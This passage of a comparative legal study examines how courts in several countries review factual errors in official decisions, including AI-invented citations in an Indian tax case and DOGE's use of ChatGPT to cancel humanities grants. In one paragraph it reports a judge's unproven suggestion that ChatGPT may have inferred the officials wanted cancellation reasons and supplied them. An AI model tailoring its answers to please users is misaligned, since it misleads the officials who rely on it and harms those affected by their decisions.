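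All three judges thought the procedure had been unfair. Justice Cooke also held that the decision was invalid because the minister had acted on a mistake about an established and material fact. The other judges did not adopt this second reason, but it became the basis for a distinct ground of review.

Cooke later explained the limits of this ground in a 1988 case about fishing quotas. The fact must be established, or be an established and recognised opinion, and an official who chooses between two reasonable views has not made a mistake. These limits are close to the second of Carnwath's conditions in E, although New Zealand judges have no fixed list of four conditions. They have also disagreed about how distinct the ground is from unreasonableness and error of law.

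In Ririnui v Landcorp Farming (2016), officials had wrongly advised ministers that a Māori group had already settled its historical claims. The ministers relied on this advice when they decided not to intervene in the sale of a farm, and the Supreme Court declared their decision unlawful. Neither this case nor Daganayasi involved software, but both are comparable to an official trusting a false AI summary, because a minister who reads a briefing also depends on someone else's account of the facts.

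The threshold is higher on an appeal limited to questions of law. Bryson v Three Foot Six (2005) concerned whether a model maker on the Lord of the Rings films was an employee. The Supreme Court said that a conclusion on the facts becomes an error of law only if it is clearly untenable.

### India: invented rulings in a tax assessment

India's High Courts can quash official decisions under Article 226 of the Constitution, but they do not normally correct findings of fact. The Supreme Court set out the main exceptions in Syed Yakoob v Radhakrishnan (1963). A court can intervene if a tribunal made a finding without any evidence, wrongly refused to admit important evidence, or let inadmissible evidence influence the result. Courts can also intervene when an official breaches natural justice, meaning the basic requirements of a fair procedure.

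The Bombay High Court relied on natural justice in KMG Wires. The company had declared an income of 3.09 crore rupees (30.9 million), but a tax officer assessed it at 27.91 crore (279.1 million). Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the order, in which the court identifies serious errors in both of the officer's additions to the company's income.

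The first addition, of about 2.16 crore, was for purchases that the officer did not accept. He stated that the supplier had not replied to a request for information, but the supplier had sent about 100 pages, including invoices and transport receipts, nearly three weeks before the assessment. The second addition, of about 22.66 crore, concerned loans from the company's directors. To justify his method, the officer cited three court decisions that did not exist. He had not warned the company about this addition or shown it how he had calculated the figure.

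The tax authority apologised for overlooking the reply and said it had corrected the citations. The court still quashed the whole assessment in October 2025. It remarked that officials must not rely blindly on AI results and should check them before use. The court did not find that the cited decisions were AI-generated, although Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* describes them that way. It said the officer had to explain where he had got them.

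The company had already filed an appeal, which is often a reason for a High Court not to intervene, but the judges did so because the procedure had been so unfair. They ordered a new assessment with a personal hearing. They also required the officer to give the company at least seven days' notice of any ruling he planned to rely on, so that it could look up each citation before he used it. The court expressed no view on how much tax was due.

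Indian courts have since considered whether a false citation matters if the law is otherwise right. In a property case from Andhra Pradesh, a trial judge had cited non-existent rulings supplied by an AI tool. The state's High Court upheld her order because she had applied the correct legal principles. But when the case reached the Supreme Court in early 2026, the judges said that basing a decision on invented rulings would be misconduct, not merely an error. The case concerned a judge's duties, so it is uncertain whether a court would quash an official's decision over a harmless false citation.

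### The omitted detention in the four systems

Suppose Mr Idris makes his claim in each country. As in the English example, neither the AI summary nor the refusal mentions his nine days in detention, and he cannot appeal to a tribunal.

Mr Idris does best in Canada. An official there may decide, usually on paper, whether someone facing deportation would be in danger at home, and the Federal Court can review that decision. He would compare the transcript with the refusal and rely on Cepeda-Gutierrez. Since the detention is important evidence of danger, the official's silence about it is a good reason to infer that she ignored it. He does not need to obtain the AI summary or even know it exists. The main drawback is that he must ask the court for permission within 15 days of learning of a decision made in Canada.

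In Australia he could not use the 1977 Act and would have to prove a jurisdictional error. SZRKT and the low threshold for materiality would help him. But, as in England, the official's silence alone might not prove that she had overlooked the detention, so he might still need the summary.

In New Zealand his position would be much the same as in England. He could rely on mistake of fact if the refusal misstated what he had said, but failure to consider relevant evidence would be a better ground if the refusal didn't mention it.

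India has no refugee statute and has not joined the Refugee Convention, so Mr Idris would have no statutory right to asylum to enforce. The UN refugee agency decides many claims there, and Indian courts cannot normally quash its decisions. KMG Wires may therefore be of limited use to him, although the tax officer in that case also overlooked evidence on the file. He could ask a High Court to stop the government from deporting him, relying on the constitutional right to life, which also protects foreigners, but the government has wide powers to expel them.

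The order changes if he can appeal on the facts. Australia and New Zealand both have tribunals that can hear most asylum claims afresh, and he could tell the tribunal about the nine days. That would be better than winning in the Federal Court of Canada, which would normally send his claim to another official to decide again.

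## How the United States and the European Union review factual errors

US judges review federal decisions mainly on the agency's own file. European Union judges ask whether the evidence was accurate and complete enough to support the conclusion. Neither system has a general rule, like the one in E v Home Secretary, that the fact must be uncontentious and the claimant not to blame for the error. The lack of such a rule should help people harmed by an AI tool's errors, but they still have to find out what the tool wrote. In an American case about ChatGPT and cancelled research grants, finding out took about eight months and a court order.

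### United States: arbitrary decisions and substantial evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, State Farm (1983), the government had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It then withdrew the requirement, reasoning that manufacturers would choose belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held the withdrawal unlawful, partly because the government had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It fails to do so if its explanation contradicts the evidence it had, or if it overlooks an important part of the problem.

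A second test, substantial evidence, applies mainly to decisions that follow a formal hearing, including those on federal disability benefits. The court asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate to support the finding. It must read the whole file, including evidence against the finding, but it does not decide whether the finding was right. For questions of fact, the two tests usually lead to the same result.

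If Mrs Shah had applied for federal disability benefits, she could argue that nothing in her sixty pages supported the 400-metre walk. As in Australia, the agency might reply that the AI summary was itself evidence. Biestek v Berryhill (2019) gives that reply a little support. An expert had testified about how many jobs a disabled man could still do, but refused to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. So a court might not reject an AI summary just because nobody can inspect how the tool produced it. But a lawyer can question an expert at a hearing, unlike an AI tool, and in Mrs Shah's case the records would show the error.

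She could still lose if the rest of the file supported the refusal, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error caused any harm.

### The reasons and the record at the time

Since Chenery (1943), American courts have judged an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If those reasons fail, the agency's lawyers cannot normally save the decision by offering better ones. The court sends the case back to the agency unless the agency would clearly reach the same result again. English courts must examine that question more closely, because they have to refuse a remedy if the same outcome was highly likely.

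The agency must also file the administrative record, meaning the material its decision-makers considered. If an official read an AI summary of an interview, the summary belongs in the record along with the transcript. The claimant can then see the tool's output even if she did not suspect that a tool was used.

In practice, the agency compiles the record itself, and courts presume that it is complete. Agencies also leave out internal discussions of what to decide, and could try to exclude AI drafts on the same ground. That argument is plausible for a draft refusal letter but weak for a summary of evidence, which is mostly factual.

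If an official decides first and an AI tool then writes a persuasive explanation, the court may be reviewing reasons that nobody had. In Department of Commerce v New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. But the case was unusual, and the evidence was unusually strong. Judges seldom let claimants question officials about their thinking without a strong sign of bad faith, so a fluent explanation with no obvious errors would probably survive review.

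### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. The grants were worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual grant-holders sued in New York.

Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026) describes how the government chose the grants. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant for its connection to DEI. Two young officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over, though neither had any experience running grants.

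Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those NEH staff had marked as having no such connection. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

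ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also answered yes for a whaling museum, apparently because the description promised an "inclusive" experience. It wrote that a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists of grants to cancel.

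Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that the rationales came from ChatGPT, but he noticed that some made no sense. He asked DOGE to keep grants whose rationales showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. The letters referred to the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention AI.

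The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record had to include everything the decision-makers had considered, "directly or indirectly", and ordered the government to add what was missing. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, it withheld another 96 as privileged, and the judge ordered it to produce all of them. The claimants' lawyers also questioned Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that both men described using ChatGPT to make the cuts. English claimants can rarely question officials under oath.

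### What the grants ruling decided

McMahon ruled for the claimants on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by discriminating against people for their views. It had also breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race and sex to select grants. Finally, DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants.

McMahon did not decide the claims that the cancellations were arbitrary. The claimants could win without them, and recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants. The case therefore does not establish that an AI tool's mistakes make a decision arbitrary. Under her reasoning, it did not matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a grant correctly. Cancelling a study of Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust because it related to DEI was as unlawful as cancelling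 a project on the history of plastics.

In England, mistake of fact would have been a suitable ground for few of these grant-holders, because whether a project relates "at all" to DEI is largely a matter of judgment, even when the answer is unreasonable. The owner of the plastics project could more easily have argued that the decision was irrational.

McMahon's most useful finding for other cases is that the government was responsible for ChatGPT's sorting of the grants by viewpoint. The government had suggested that the sorting was ChatGPT's doing, but she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool and written the question, and the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. An agency that adopts a tool's false statement about an asylum seeker would have the same difficulty blaming the tool.

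She also said it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them, but she did not make this a finding. The wording of the question may be enough to explain ChatGPT's answers, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity if the question is whether it does so "at all".

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and tell everyone affected about the ruling. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in a different court. By the end of June the agency was offering to reinstate the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). The government still appealed on 6 July. In August McMahon told the government to set aside 2.5 per cent of the money for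 the claimants' possible legal fees.

The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, says the appeals court is considering the equal protection question. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a related dispute about research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Declining to hear a case does not settle the law, so the New York ruling could still be overturned on appeal.

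### An inaccurate formula in Idaho

An older case, K.W. v Armstrong, did depend on whether a tool was accurate. In 2011 Idaho used a formula to set new, lower care budgets for many adults with developmental disabilities. The state refused to disclose how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. A federal court stopped the cuts while the case went on and made the state explain the formula.

The claimants' experts could then examine the formula. The state had built it from a small and unreliable set of past cases, after discarding many records that contained errors, and had not properly checked whether the budgets it produced were adequate. In 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The court also found the letters announcing the cuts unlawful, because people could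 not tell from them what to challenge.

The APA did not apply because it covers federal agencies, and Idaho is a state. The ruling is still more useful to someone like Mr Idris than the grants case, because the judge treated inaccuracy as a legal wrong in itself. Its usefulness is limited, though, because due process protects people who already receive a benefit more securely than those applying for one, and because the ruling concerned a fixed formula, which, unlike a generative tool, makes the same errors for everyone.

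### European Union: careful examination

EU law binds the EU's own institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU rules on matters such as customs or asylum. Its basic duty of inquiry comes from Technische Universität München (1991). A German university had bought an electron microscope from Japan and wanted to import it free of customs duty, which EU law allowed only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission consulted a group of experts, who said that a European manufacturer did make one, so the university had to pay the customs duty.

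The Court of Justice held the Commission's decision invalid. The Commission had always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information, but nothing showed that the group's members had the scientific knowledge to judge this microscope. The university also had no proper chance to put its case. The court held that officials with wide discretion must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

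An official is in much the same position as the Commission if they adopt every summary an AI tool produces, have no other view of the evidence and do not know whether the tool is reliable. The comparison does not hold if the official also reads the transcript.

### Accurate, reliable and complete evidence

Tetra Laval (2005) sets out what EU judges must check when they review the Commission's evidence. The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles, predicting that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. It argued that the lower court had interfered too much with its economic judgment. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some discretion, but held that judges must still establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether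 it includes all the information needed to assess the situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

These questions fit the errors of generative tools well. An invented therapist's assessment is not accurate evidence. A summary that leaves out nine days in police detention is incomplete, and Mr Idris would not have to prove what the official believed. A judge can also examine a disputed fact instead of rejecting the claim because the fact is disputed. But where the evidence is sound and the decision calls for a complex assessment, the court still defers to the institution's assessment unless it contains an obvious error.

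For most people, a national authority applies EU law, so a national court hears their case. In asylum cases, EU law requires that court to examine the facts and the law in full and as they stand at the time of the hearing. Mr Idris could simply tell the court about his detention.

### France: whether the facts are true

French administrative courts have checked facts since the First World War. Camino (1916) concerned a mayor of Hendaye whom the government had removed for allegedly disrespecting the dead, including by having a coffin brought into the cemetery through a gap in the wall. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found from the case file that the accusations were false and annulled his removal. It would check whether the events had happened, but not whether removal was a wise punishment. Lawyers call this kind of review a check on the "material accuracy" of the facts.

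The government decision in Trépont (1922) resembles one based on a fabricated source even more closely. The government had removed a senior official "at his own request". He had made no request, so the court annulled the decision, regardless of how the false statement had got into it.

The French judge also helps collect evidence. In Barel (1954), candidates for the national school of administration said that a minister had excluded them for their supposed communist opinions. The Conseil d'État asked for the files and the minister did not produce them, so the court treated the allegation as proved. If the AI summary of her case had disappeared, a French claimant would have a better precedent than an English claimant, provided she first gave the court serious reasons to think that the summary had misled the official.

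A French court may let a decision stand despite a factual error if the authority had other, sound reasons and would have made the same decision on those alone.

### The right to an explanation

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. She asked the credit agency for this information but received very little.

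The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

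This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court of Justice held that these include a credit score on which someone else relies heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a council that refused everyone with a low score. It is uncertain whether it would apply to an interview summary, since a summary describes evidence and does not rate the person.

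Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a human uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. If the person affected considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and helping officials examine asylum applications. The list also includes systems for running critical infrastructure, but Article 86 does not cover them.

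Under a large exception, a system on the list is not high-risk if it performs only a minor or preparatory task and poses no significant risk to people's rights. An asylum authority would probably argue that a summary is preparatory. The claimant would answer that it is much more than that, because an official may read the summary instead of the evidence.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 do not appear to change that date. But under the amendments, the rules that define which of the listed systems are high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that definition, so people probably cannot rely on it before then. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

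### Three differences from England

The United States has the clearest rule on who must produce the record. The agency must file what its decision-makers considered, whereas an English public body under the duty of candour gives an account of the relevant facts and might leave out a summary it does not think relevant. The grants case shows the weakness of relying on the agency to file the record honestly. The claimants in that case included national associations with good lawyers, but a single asylum seeker might have had to accept the 27 documents. In France the judge can call for the file, so less depends on the claimant's resources.

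English courts are strict about which factual mistakes count, but they do not defer to the official once the fact is established. American courts consider a wider range of mistakes but accept any finding that a reasonable person could have made. The EU test is the strictest of the three for incomplete summaries. The result should be much the same in all three systems when material was simply invented, as with Mrs Shah's assessment or the Moroccan policy note.

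American and EU law differ most over whether the person affected learns that AI was used. No general American statute requires a federal agency to tell her, and the letters to the grant-holders did not mention it. English law is similar for AI-assisted decisions, unless a court accepts the argument that fairness requires disclosure. From December 2027, the AI Act will generally require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This requirement matters more than the right to an explanation in Article 86, because people who don't know that a system was used won't know to ask for an explanation of it.

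France already has such a rule for its public bodies. They must state in an individual decision that it was based on algorithmic processing, with exceptions for matters such as national security, and the person can ask how much the processing contributed and what data it used. A French official could still argue that she based her decision on the interview, not the summary. If she lost, Mr Idris would read about the tool in his refusal letter, on the day his time to challenge the refusal began to run.
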